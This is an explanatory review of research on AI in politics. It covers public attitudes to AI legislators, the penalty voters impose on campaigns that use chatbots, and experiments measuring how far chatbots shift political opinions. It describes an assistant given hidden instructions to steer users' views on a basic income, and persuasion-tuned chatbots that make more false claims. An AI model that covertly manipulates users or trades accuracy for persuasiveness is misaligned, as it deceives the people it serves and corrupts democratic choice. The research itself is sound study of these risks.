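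Distrust of government doesn't fully explain support for AI in politics. Pickering and colleagues found that for each step up a seven-point scale of trust in government, support for AI that assists MPs rose by 0.10 points in the UK and 0.08 in Japan, before they took attitudes to AI into account. Trust also went with greater support for AI decisions in Japan, but was not significantly related to it in the UK. People who distrust politicians may also distrust AI that they expect politicians to buy and control.

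Both findings could be correct if distrust of politicians affects answers mainly when a pollster brings it up. Someone who has just read that politicians are ineffective may compare AI with the worst politicians they can think of, while someone who gets a neutral question may compare it with their idea of how a parliament should work. A pollster could test this by removing the question's introduction for a random half of the sample.

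Respondents to the three questions in the table were not told whether they could remove the AI if it governed badly. They may have assumed they could, or may not have thought about it. The AI also had no name, face or voice, so the answers concern algorithms in general and may not apply to a virtual politician such as AI Steve or Diella.

### The AI penalty

Voters are much more likely to meet AI as a campaign's messenger than as a member of parliament. Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch studied reactions to such messengers in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, an experiment run in February and March 2026 with 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain. They varied two things at once in a 2×2 design, which produced four groups of about 450 people in each country.

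Participants first named a political or social issue that mattered to them. They then imagined being contacted by a campaign with a different position on that issue. Half imagined a human campaigner, and half an AI chatbot. In each half, some read that the campaigner or chatbot would share information and answer questions, "leaving it to you what to do with this information". The others read that it would try to change their opinion with persuasion techniques and adapt its arguments to what they said. Participants read for about 20 seconds on average, then rated the outreach on scales from 1 to 7.

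The AI penalty is the drop in people's evaluation of outreach when it comes from AI and not from a human. If A is the average rating in a group that read about a chatbot and H is the average in a group that read about a human, the effect of AI is

½ × [(A − H when informing) + (A − H when persuading)].

The researchers calculated the effect of persuasion in the same way, by comparing persuasive with informational outreach and averaging over human and AI contacts. The table gives both effects in points on the seven-point scale.

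| What people rated | Effect of AI, US | Effect of AI, UK | Effect of persuasion, US | Effect of persuasion, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptability of the outreach | −0.58 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.57 |
| Positive impact | −0.44 | −0.31 | −0.30 | −0.31 |
| Threat to their freedom | +0.19 | +0.27 | +0.87 | +0.79 |
| Intention to avoid campaigns in future | +0.38 | +0.50 | +0.42 | +0.56 |
| Negative judgement of the organisation | +0.55 | +0.48 | +0.38 | +0.40 |
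| Willingness to take part | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.18 | −0.23 |

In both countries, using AI made the outreach less acceptable to people and lowered their opinion of the organisation responsible, each by about 0.4 standard deviations. On a scale where 4 is neutral and higher numbers are worse, the average judgement of the organisation in the United States went from about 4.1 with a human campaigner to about 4.7 with a chatbot. People did not like the other side's human campaigners either, but they objected to them less than to chatbots.

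The researchers asked participants whether an organisation using this approach was untrustworthy, harmed its own cause, deserved support and "should be publicly held accountable". Agreement with the last item, the experiment's closest measure of views on accountability, averaged 4.76 in the United States and 5.08 in Britain across all four groups, higher than for any of the other three items. Those averages include people who had read about human campaigners, so they do not show a demand for accountability specific to AI.

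People seem to dislike AI and persuasion for different reasons. Persuasion had by far the larger effect on whether they felt their freedom was threatened. This fits reactance theory, which holds that people resist when someone seems to be limiting their freedom to think or do as they like. AI had the larger effect on whether they agreed that this "is not how campaigns should operate". Many people think campaigns shouldn't use a chatbot, even one that only answers questions and so puts little pressure on anyone.

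The persuasion penalty is harder to interpret than the AI penalty. Participants in the persuasive groups read that someone would try to change their opinion, and those who later agreed that the outreach "tried to pressure me" were partly repeating what they had read. Only the persuasive versions mentioned adapting arguments to the listener, so some of the penalty may be for tailoring. A campaigner who argued openly for a position without tailoring the arguments might do better.

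In both countries, the AI penalty on the organisation and on willingness to deal with campaigns in future was also larger among participants who saw more risks in AI. In the United States, the penalty was smaller among people who felt more warmly towards those who disagreed with them.

### Why people were just as willing to take part

AI changed every rating except willingness to take part in the conversation. The confidence intervals exclude a drop of more than about 0.2 points in either country, so a large effect is unlikely. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that willingness was already so low that it had little room to fall. Hardly anyone is eager to discuss an issue they care deeply about with the opposing campaign, whether with a human or an AI.

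That explanation has limits, because the average was 3.58 in the United States and 3.80 in Britain, well above the minimum of 1, and persuasion did significantly reduce willingness in Britain. AI may also attract some people and put off others. In Britain, people who avoided political conversations reacted more favourably to the chatbot, relative to a human, than people who did not. Someone who dreads an argument may find it easier to type questions to a machine, which they can't offend and can stop using at any moment.

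The response rates vendors advertise are therefore a poor guide to what voters think. On these results, a campaign could get no fewer replies after replacing its volunteers with AI, even though the people it contacted thought less of it, and it would have to ask them to find out.

### Why the two penalties did not multiply

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had predicted that AI would make persuasion worse. Human campaigners are members of society who can feel embarrassed or regret what they said. A machine lacks these restraints, so its attempts at persuasion might seem more calculating. The researchers had preregistered this prediction, publishing it before they collected the data, so they could not quietly drop it after seeing the results.

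To test it, they compared the effect of AI in the two kinds of outreach:

interaction = (A − H when persuading) − (A − H when informing).

In Britain, AI did less damage in persuasive outreach than in informational outreach on four of the six ratings, the opposite of what we would expect if AI made persuasion worse. For negative judgement of the organisation, the average effect of AI was 0.48 points and the interaction was −0.30. Splitting that difference evenly around the average gives an AI effect of about 0.63 points for informational outreach and 0.33 for persuasive outreach. For positive impact, AI lowered the rating by about 0.5 points in informational outreach and about 0.1 in persuasive outreach.

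Persuasive AI outreach got the worst evaluations overall, but they were less bad than the separate penalties for persuasion and for AI would suggest. The researchers' explanation is that people forming an impression tend to average the good and bad things they know about something instead of adding them up, and become less sensitive to each further fault. A participant who had already marked the outreach down for trying to persuade had less reason to mark it down again for coming from a machine.

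In the United States, none of the interactions was statistically significant. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch think this may be because American campaigns are longer and contact voters more often, so persuasion shocks Americans less and leaves more room for AI to lower their opinion. But the American estimates all have the same sign as the British ones and are just smaller. The two countries may therefore differ less than the significance tests suggest, and one experiment in each is not enough to attribute any difference to their campaign traditions.

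The AI penalty tended to be largest for informational outreach, so organisations that use AI to inform people can't assume the public will accept a chatbot because it isn't trying to persuade them. The Wisconsin texts' offer to answer questions about Chris Taylor probably avoided some of the persuasion penalty, at least among people who took it at face value, but it would not have reduced the penalty for using AI.

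### AI as a moderator of public discussion

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) had found an AI penalty a year earlier, outside a campaign. For *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, they surveyed 1,850 people in Germany about organised discussions between citizens on political questions. These discussions require tasks such as choosing the participants, summarising arguments, checking facts and dealing with disruptive behaviour. The researchers gave each person descriptions of six such tasks, drawn at random from 12, and attributed three to a human and three to AI.

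People rated the quality of the discussion lower when AI performed the task. Their ratings covered, among other things, whether the process was fair, whether they trusted it and whether people like them would find it hard to be heard. They were also less willing to take part, unlike participants in the later campaign experiment.

The difference in willingness might come from the setting. People who join a discussion expect others to listen to them, and AI moderation threatens that expectation in a way an AI campaigner does not. The difference might also come from the experiments' design. Each German participant could compare human and AI versions, whereas each participant in the later campaign experiment saw only one. The campaign experiment is more realistic in this respect, because a voter who gets an AI text usually has no human version to compare it with.

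The penalty was smaller for people who saw benefits in AI and larger for those who saw risks. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch warn of a "deliberative divide" in which attitudes to AI, as well as older divides such as education, affect who joins in public discussion. If governments consulted citizens mainly through AI, the people most worried about the technology might be the least likely to voice that worry in the consultations.

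People who tended to attribute human qualities to AI were also less put off by it. A name and a face might encourage people to see an AI persona this way, but the study does not show that this would make them more accepting. It compared people who already differed in how they see machines, and it did not vary how human the AI appeared.

### Whether parties pay for using AI

People who think worse of an unnamed organisation for using AI might still forgive a party they have supported for years. Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke tested this with real parties in three American studies, reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024).

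The first study surveyed 1,199 people about 15 ways campaigns use AI. Five were for running the campaign (such as automated drafting of content), five for reaching voters (such as personalised appeals) and five for deceiving them (such as fake recordings of opponents). Each person saw three uses of each kind and said, among other things, whether each use worried them and whether it broke the norms of campaigning. People generally disliked AI in campaigns and were especially critical of deception.

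In the third study, 4,451 Republicans, Democrats and independents read about deceptive uses of AI by the Democrats, deceptive uses by the Republicans, or nothing. Reading about a party's deception did not significantly lower its favourability among its supporters or its opponents. The researchers had expected supporters to excuse their own party and opponents to punish it. Opponents may already have thought so little of the party that another offence made no difference.

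This result seems to conflict with the AI penalty on organisations, because deception is surely worse than a chatbot that identifies itself. Much of the gap is probably because the two studies asked people to judge different things. In the 2026 experiment, people judged "an organization using this approach", knowing only that it used the approach and disagreed with them. In the earlier study, people judged the Democratic or Republican Party, which they already knew a lot about. Someone can sincerely believe that a tactic makes an organisation less trustworthy without changing their opinion of a party that uses it.

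Little-known candidates are closer to the unnamed organisation and may have more to lose than established parties. The same applies to an outside committee such as Defend Our Courts, although it does not need votes. Neither experiment measured voting or tested whom people blame when an AI persona makes a specific error.

People who learned about deceptive uses of AI became more supportive of strict regulation, including a complete ban on developing it. Jungherr and colleagues see a mismatch, because the party that deceives voters keeps any benefit and loses little support, while the public's anger falls on the technology as a whole, including on campaigns that use it honestly. Voters noticed the deception and knew who was responsible, but did not hold the party accountable.

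### What a description can reveal

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch justify asking about an imagined conversation by arguing that most people will hear about campaign chatbots from the news before they use one. That is a fair defence for first impressions, but a real conversation could improve those impressions if the chatbot is helpful and polite, or worsen them if it gives an evasive answer that confirms the voter's suspicions.

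The campaign in the 2026 experiment also always opposed the participant's view on an issue they cared about. The researchers think this probably made the persuasion penalty larger than it would be on a minor issue, but affected the AI penalty less. The experiment did not test how voters react to a chatbot from a campaign they agree with. They may be more lenient, as they often are with their own side, or they may be disappointed that the campaign did not send a person.

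The most important condition was that every participant in the AI groups knew about the AI. Voters appear to hold the use of AI against the human principal, at least in their opinions, but they can do so only if someone tells them about it. An honest campaign that discloses its use of AI could therefore lose goodwill that a secretive rival keeps. The same two researchers examined this problem in a separate experiment on disclosure. The risk of losing goodwill also gives the vendors' clients a sound reason for their silence.

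## Persuasion by chatbots in survey experiments

In December 2025, two teams published experiments in which people gave their opinions before and after talking with a chatbot that tried to change their minds. The experiments on the AI penalty had asked people to imagine a campaign chatbot. Both teams found that conversations of a few minutes moved political opinions, by a point or two on a 100-point scale in some cases and by more than ten in others.

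### Chatbots in three national elections

For *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, published in *Nature*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues recruited 2,306 Americans in late August and early September 2024. Participants rated their preference between the presidential candidates from 0 (Kamala Harris) to 100 (Donald Trump) and said how they would vote. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot that argued for either Harris or Trump. They also randomised the topic, which was either the policy issue that mattered most to the participant or the personal quality the participant valued most in a candidate. After three rounds of messages, everyone answered the questions about the candidates again.

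The researchers gave the chatbot each participant's initial answers and told it to be polite and fact-based. They also told it to increase support for its candidate, and to make participants more likely to vote if they already favoured that candidate and less likely if they did not.

In conversations about policy, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump, according to Cornell University's account of the research (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*). The difference between the two chatbots' effects may be due to chance, since Lin and colleagues describe the pro-Trump one only as "directionally less effective".

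Someone who moves from 100 to 98 on the scale will still vote for Trump, so the researchers also asked people whom they would choose if the election were held that day. The share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after conversations with the pro-Harris chatbot (95 per cent interval 1.2 to 3.1), and the share choosing Trump rose by 1.4 points after conversations with the pro-Trump one (0.6 to 2.3). Among people who had initially said they would not vote for the chatbot's candidate, one in 21 switched to Harris and one in 35 to Trump, according to Briefly's *Chatbots Are Surprisingly Effective at Swaying Voters*. These shares are higher because they leave out people who already supported the candidate.

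The effects were much larger in Canada and Poland, where the team repeated the experiment around the 2025 national elections with 1,530 people in Canada and 2,118 in Poland. The chatbots argued for Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre in Canada and for Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki in Poland. They moved opposing voters' attitudes and voting intentions by about 10 points.

Lin and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. Americans had already heard a great deal about Trump and, to a lesser extent, Harris. The American chatbot was also told to discourage opponents from voting while trying to win them over, which may have sent mixed messages. The team dropped that instruction for Canada. A smaller experiment in Massachusetts supports the first explanation. Its chatbots argued for or against legalising psychedelic drugs, which fewer people had firm views on, and the effects again reached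 double digits. If familiarity is the reason, chatbots should be most persuasive about obscure candidates and ballot measures.

About a third of the American effect remained an average of 41 days later, when 84 per cent of the participants answered again. A shift of 3.9 points would therefore have shrunk to about 1.3. The researchers told participants what the study was about before election day to avoid influencing the election, so nobody knows whether the conversations would have changed votes.

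Whether these effects are large depends on the comparison. Waldron describes the 3.9-point shift as roughly four times the effect of advertisements tested during the 2016 and 2020 elections. Lin and colleagues were more cautious in their replies to *Nature*'s reviewers, writing that the effects were "not that much larger" than those of traditional advertising, particularly in the United States. David Rand, a senior author of both December studies, told *Scientific American* that the American shift was "not a huge effect".

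*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) tested chatbots against campaign videos of 30 to 60 seconds, with 5,267 people and three policy issues. The chatbots were almost exactly as persuasive as the videos. Newer evidence is more favourable to AI, at least when the humans it competes with also have to persuade by text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, the best performers in a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions. AI was more persuasive than the experts.

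### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The second December study, published in *Science*, investigated what makes chatbots persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, talked with a chatbot for two to ten turns, and rated the statement again. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in average opinion between these participants and a comparison group that no chatbot had tried to persuade.

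Hackenburg's team found that talking with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, was 41 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and that 36 to 42 per cent of the conversation's effect remained a month later. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The Hackenburg result deserves more weight because its sample was large enough to detect differences that smaller studies can easily miss.

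The researchers then compared several ways to make a chatbot more persuasive.

| Change | Gain in persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one of similar size | 3.50 |
| Software that picks the most persuasive reply, added to open-source models | 2.32 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.59 |
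| The same reply-picking software, added to commercial models | 0.63 |
| Personalisation | 0.43 |

The two versions of GPT-4o differed in their post-training, the further training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned to predict text. The reply-picking software was the researchers' own form of post-training. They trained a second model, called a reward model, on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

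This method raised the effect of a small open-source model from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. This matters for accountability because OpenAI could cut off Victor Miller and the makers of the Dean Phillips bot only by withdrawing its service, and no company can do that to a campaign or a hoaxer who runs a small model on their own computer.

Chatbots told to present facts and evidence were the most persuasive, moving opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 points for those told only to be as persuasive as they could. Two well-known techniques, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did worse than simply telling the chatbot to be persuasive. Moral reframing means presenting an argument in terms of the listener's own values. In deep canvassing, a campaigner listens at length and exchanges personal stories.

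Personalisation added less than one point, whether the researchers put a participant's views into the instructions or trained the model on personal data. Lin and colleagues found something similar in Poland, where a chatbot told not to personalise was about as persuasive as the standard one. These results weaken the fear that campaigns will use personal data to find each voter's psychological weaknesses. They don't affect the separate worry that a campaign could hide false promises by making different ones to different voters.

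The successful methods all produced many factual claims. Across the instructions, each extra checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. That is only a correlation, but the experiments in Canada and Poland provide a causal test. Lin's team told some of the chatbots not to use facts, and one of these compared Carney to a ship's captain in turbulent waters and then to a skilled gardener. The chatbots given this instruction were much less persuasive.

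A reviewer called the no-facts instruction "extremely lobotomizing" because it also banned critical thinking and rational argument. The test therefore shows that facts and reasoning matter together, but it can't separate their effects. The conversations had their largest effects on opponents, which still counts against the theory that partisans ignore evidence they don't like.

### The trade-off with accuracy

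Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of the chatbots' claims with an AI system that could search the web, after comparing its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The system rated 81 per cent of the claims as accurate. But the methods that made chatbots more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, up from fewer than 10, and the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent.

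The researchers also estimated the effect of a chatbot that combined the most persuasive model, instructions and training. It would move opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which six or seven (30 per cent) would be inaccurate. The average chatbot in the study made fewer than six, of which about one was inaccurate.

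The false claims do not seem to explain why the chatbots persuade people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. In Lin's experiments, the chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates were less accurate in all three countries but no more effective. Waldron reports that Rand suspects a chatbot pushed to supply more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts to invent them.

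Some of the inaccuracies were a matter of judgement. One chatbot said Harris had been consistent in her commitment to issues such as healthcare and immigration reform. The fact-checking system marked this as inaccurate because she had changed her position on several of them. A human canvasser might well have made the same claim, and many supporters would have agreed.

A campaign can mislead voters without anyone deciding to lie, because telling a chatbot to use plenty of evidence sounds responsible. This resembles Matthias's responsibility gap, but the trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy has been public knowledge since 2025, so a campaign that gave the instruction today could hardly call the result unforeseeable. Newer models may make fewer errors than those in the study, which date from spring 2025 or earlier. A campaign could find out by checking a sample of its own chatbot's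 conversations.

### What a name, face or voice adds

Neither study tested a persona. The chatbots had no face or voice, did not speak as a politician and did not claim to work for a campaign. Participants knew they were talking with AI and, according to Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2025), knew it would try to persuade them. But in their methods, Lin and colleagues report telling participants that the purpose was to see how humans and AI interact, and that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental. Many participants probably worked out the real aim once the chatbot began to praise one candidate. Still, what they had been told was accurate about the AI's identity but misleading about its intent.

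That statement may have made the chatbots more persuasive. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that when people were given short messages implying that ChatGPT was biased against their party, it still corrected some of their mistaken beliefs, but fewer, and they argued back more. A chatbot that introduced itself as working for Harris would therefore probably have moved Trump supporters by less than 3.9 points.

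No published experiment appears to vary a campaign chatbot's name, face or voice while keeping its arguments the same. The nearest recent evidence is from a study about the environment. *Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026) randomly assigned 576 Americans to one of six groups. Four groups each spoke with a different animated avatar: a beluga whale, the activist Greta Thunberg, the actor Emma Watson or an unnamed woman. A fifth group typed to a text chatbot, and the sixth had no conversation. All five chatbots had the same environmental facts. Before and after, participants chose between two versions of each of four household products, one with less packaging than the other.

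People who talked with any of the avatars chose between 0.4 and 0.6 more low-packaging products, out of four, than people who had no conversation. The text chatbot had no effect on these choices. The avatars of Thunberg and Watson did not increase low-packaging choices significantly more than the avatar of an unnamed woman.

Comparing the unnamed woman with the text chatbot is the fairest test of a face and voice, because both had similar neutral instructions. The woman avatar led to 0.4 more low-packaging choices than the text chatbot (interval 0.1 to 0.7). Its users also spoke instead of typing, so the difference could come from the face, the voice or the act of speaking. The whale, Thunberg and Watson also had their own persuasive styles, so comparisons involving them don't isolate the effect of identity.

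The effect did not extend to politics, as none of the conversations changed support for climate policies or made people more willing to donate or to share information about the climate. A hypothetical choice of soap may be easier to influence than an opinion about a tax. But the experiment was too small to rule out modest political effects. With about 95 people in each group, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. On a scale with a standard deviation of 25, that is 10 points, far more than the effect of the pro-Harris chatbot.

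Other cues have also made little difference. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) reports that persuasion did not depend on which country people thought the model came from. Participants noticed the cue but did not argue back harder or attack the source because of it. Studies that vary whether people believe they are talking with a human have mostly found little difference too.

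Some combinations of human-like features may reduce trust. *Will you donate money to a chatbot?* (2024) describes earlier research in which people trusted an artificial speaker less when it had a human face and a synthetic voice, or a synthetic face and a human voice. AI Mark pairs a cartoon face with an MP's real voice, so it might have a similar problem, though nobody has tested this.

These studies suggest that a chatbot's arguments matter more than its identity, unless people can tell from the identity that the chatbot is on the other side. With an AI double of a politician, people can always tell which side it is on. Voters who like the politician may be more receptive to the double than to an anonymous chatbot, and voters who dislike the politician may be less receptive. If so, the two effects could cancel out in an average across all voters.

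A persona might also work by getting people to start or continue a conversation. *Whale You Go Green?* could not test this because everyone assigned to a chatbot had to talk to it for at least five minutes.

### From a paid conversation to a campaign

Because the researchers assigned conversations at random, they can be confident that the conversations changed opinions. Participants also seemed to find them engaging. In the British study, people could collect their fee after two turns but stayed for seven on average, or about nine minutes. But they had all signed up for a paid study. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) points out that voters outside an experiment can ignore a chatbot altogether.

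If all of the roughly 10,000 Wisconsin voters who replied to the texts had completed a full conversation and reacted like the Americans who talked with the pro-Harris chatbot, Chris Taylor would have gained about 210 votes. Even if they had all started out as opponents and reacted as strongly as opponents in Canada and Poland, she would have gained only about 1,000. People who answer a political text may be easier or harder to persuade than survey participants, but the low response rate limits the total either way. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* reports that opinions barely changed when researchers tested AI persuasion outside a survey.

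Each participant in the December studies also heard from only one side. In an election, someone who talks with one candidate's chatbot may later see the opponent's advertisement or talk with the opponent's chatbot. If both chatbots were equally persuasive, much of their effect could cancel out among people who talked with both. The advantage would go to the campaign that reached more voters, which is often the one with more money.

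A change of opinion also may not lead to action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with almost 18,000 responses, which found that AI could get people to act as well as change their minds. This makes it harder to dismiss the earlier results as polite agreement with a chatbot, although the people in these experiments had still agreed to take part in research.

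The December studies also do not measure how using a chatbot affects a candidate's reputation. Researchers ran the chatbots, so participants had no reason to think less of Harris or Trump for using AI. A real campaign's chatbot might persuade a voter about housing policy while making her trust the candidate less. To find the net effect, researchers would have to name the campaign as the chatbot's sponsor and measure the same participants' views on the policy and trust in the candidate.

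## Persuasion in everyday use and what it costs

A chatbot can change people's minds about a subject only if they talk with it about that subject. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that researchers have focused too much on how a message affects each person who sees it, when its total effect also depends on how many people it reaches. In most survey experiments, researchers set that number themselves by paying participants to have the conversation. A field experiment published in November 2026 mostly let users decide whether to have it.

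### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla built a general AI assistant much like ChatGPT and recruited registered voters to use it. It could search the web, read files and hold spoken conversations, and participants could import their preferences from the assistant they already used. They spent four weeks getting used to it, with tasks such as planning a trip, before any persuasion began.

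The subject was a universal basic income, a regular government payment to every person with no conditions attached. The researchers chose it because few Americans have firm opinions about it and because it comes up naturally in conversations about work, money and taxes. On 4 August 2026 they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups:

- 1,422 people used an assistant with hidden instructions to argue against their existing view of a basic income.
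- 1,106 people used the same assistant without those instructions.
- 632 people also used the ordinary assistant, and then had one openly persuasive conversation about a basic income during the final survey.

The assistant had hidden instructions to argue for a basic income with opponents and against it with supporters. It was to wait for a natural opening and add one or two sentences, at most once per conversation. Participants knew that the study might expose them to persuasive information, but not what the assistant would try to persuade them of. Asking the assistant would probably not have told them, because the default model did not reveal its instructions in tests before the launch.

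| Change towards the side the AI argued | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Yes/no item, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

Brackets show 95 per cent intervals. In the yes/no item, support for a payment of $1,500 a month counts as a vote for it in an imaginary referendum, and neutral answers count as votes against.

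One open conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of hidden remarks. The real gap is probably smaller, because people gave their opinions right after the open conversation, whereas some had last read a hidden remark weeks before giving theirs. The team had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the hidden persuasion had so little effect. As a result, nobody knows how much of the 21-point shift would have lasted.

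### Why the hidden remarks did so little

Velez and his colleagues' first explanation is that the subject rarely came up. The assistant mentioned a basic income in about 3.4 per cent of the treated group's conversations, and 40 per cent of the group never encountered it. That share would have been higher, but after five weeks, when only a third of the group had encountered the subject, the researchers added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home screen.

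Rarity can't be the whole explanation, though. The hidden instructions raised the share of people who encountered the intended argument at least once by 51 percentage points. If the instructions affected only the people who encountered the argument because of them, the average effect on those people was 0.034/0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations, which is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier use of the assistant offered the most openings encountered more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

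The arguments were also short. In a typical conversation with the biased assistant, the sentences about a basic income totaled about 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Their effect may also have faded quickly. It was about 0.10 standard deviations among people who had a conversation where the subject could come up in the 24 hours before the final survey, although these people were not a random group.

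Secrecy alone does not seem to prevent persuasion. In an earlier pilot, the team paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant and gave half of them a version with hidden instructions to emphasise social media's benefits for mental health. This version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations compared with a balanced one, and by 0.10 three weeks later, but the effect had almost gone after nine weeks. Hidden instructions can therefore work when the subject is certain to come up for another reason. With a campaign's chatbot it usually is, because anyone who answers its text expects to discuss the candidate.

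On average, users of the biased assistant were slightly more likely than the comparison group to call it biased and to think it was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it (differences of 0.11 to 0.13 standard deviations). A company that biased its assistant could therefore lose customers, but users who vaguely sensed the bias would not know from that what the company wanted or who had decided on it. Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders could detect such persuasion through audits, since it has to appear in the assistant's replies. Auditors could repeatedly ask a public assistant the same questions and look for changes in its answers. Auditing a campaign's texts is harder, because the auditors would first have to get onto the campaign's list.

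### What a persuaded voter costs

Kalla had earlier studied the cost of persuading people with chatbots, working with Zhongren Chen, Quan Le and three others. The preprint of their paper, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, puts it at $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with about $100 for conventional advertising. The journal version gives $48 to $75, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* Both versions count voters as persuaded if they come to support a policy, though this may not change which candidates they vote for.

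The calculation is

cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person ÷ share of those people who are persuaded.

The share comes from an experiment on whether immigrants without legal status should pay the lower fees that state colleges charge residents. About a month after people talked with a chatbot or watched a video of a teacher, their support for the policy was about five percentage points higher than in the comparison group. The researchers assumed that a chatbot would have this full effect in real life, but that advertisements would have 1 per cent of it, because viewers outside an experiment are much less attentive.

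| Way of reaching people | Cost per person | Share persuaded | Cost per persuaded voter | Largest total the researchers estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05% | $100 | 21,000 |
| Facebook-style advertisement inviting people to chat | $3.68 | 5% | $74 | Not given |
| The same, with $1 for chatting | $2.64 | 5% | $53 | 57,000 |
| Paid participants on Prolific, a survey website | $2.39 | 5% | $48 | 5,500 |

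The researchers ran the two chat advertisements themselves, on platforms owned by Meta. The first cost $199.74 and led to 55 conversations, or $3.63 each. Running the language model added about five cents. The YouTube price is what campaign professionals said they paid in 2024.

Chatbots look cheaper largely because the calculation discounts the experimental effect of advertisements but not that of chatbots. The researchers asked 12 experts how much of an advertisement's effect would survive in the real world, and used the lowest answer, 1 per cent. The median answer, 14 per cent, would bring the cost of advertising down to about $7 per persuaded voter. A chatbot that people reached through an unpaid advertisement would cost more than $100 per persuaded voter if its real effect were below 3.7 points instead of 5. The researchers acknowledge that the effect could be that small, because the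 Prolific participants seemed from their transcripts to be more persuadable, or more willing to engage, than people who came through Meta.

Better models could lower the cost. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that newer chatbots raised support for the tuition policy by 20.3 points immediately after the conversation, compared with 13.5 points for a short campaign video. If the lasting effect were also about 50% larger, at 7.5 points, the chatbot estimates would fall to between $32 and $49. This is a guess, because the experiment did not include a follow-up.

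Even with a better model, a chatbot can persuade only people who agree to talk to it, whereas an advertisement plays to anyone watching the video. Of the 8,253 people who saw the offer of $1, only 73 wrote two or more messages. The estimate of 57,000 persuaded voters assumes that this rate would hold if 130 million American adults saw the offer, nearly 16,000 times as many people. That estimate is larger than the YouTube total, so the researchers' conclusion that traditional methods are easier to scale up depends on doubting that the rate would hold. They had good reason to doubt it, since people tend to respond more to invitations from a university than from other organisations.

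### A million campaign texts

The same method gives a rough idea of what an AI campaign agent could achieve by text. Figures reported by NPR and Wisconsin Public Radio suggest that about 1 per cent of texts lead to a conversation, so a million texts would produce about 10,000. The number of votes gained is then

1,000,000 × 0.01 × share of those people who change their vote.

Experiments give very different values for that share.

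| Extra votes per 100 conversations | Where the figure comes from | Votes gained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | The pro-Harris chatbot, if a third of its effect lasts | 70 |
| 2.1 | The pro-Harris chatbot, straight after the conversation | 210 |
| 5 | The lasting effect on policy support in the cost study | 500 |
| 10 | Chatbots' effect on opposing voters in Canada and Poland | 1,000 |
| 21 | One open conversation about a basic income | 2,100 |

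The low figures are more relevant to a famous candidate and the high ones to an obscure candidate or ballot measure. All of them depend on these assumptions:

- Each text goes to a different person, and everyone who replies has a full conversation.
- People who reply react as the participants in the experiments did.
- They all vote, and they vote as their survey answers would suggest.
- The other side does not win them back.
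- The text has no effect on the 990,000 people who don't reply.

The first assumption is generous, because the Wisconsin figure counts everyone who replied. If only 10 to 20 per cent of them exchange ten or more texts, as Vector Political's figures suggest, and only those exchanges persuade anyone, the estimate falls from 210 votes to between 21 and 42.

People who answer a campaign's text also differ from paid participants. Some already support the candidate, so persuading them gains no votes, and others write to complain. A few may be undecided voters with a real question, who could be easier to persuade than someone taking a survey for money. Some evidence suggests that survey-takers are easier to persuade, though. In tests on Prolific before the field experiment, one conversation about a basic income moved opinions by 0.56 or 0.82 standard deviations, depending on the model, compared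 with 0.36 among the registered voters in the experiment itself.

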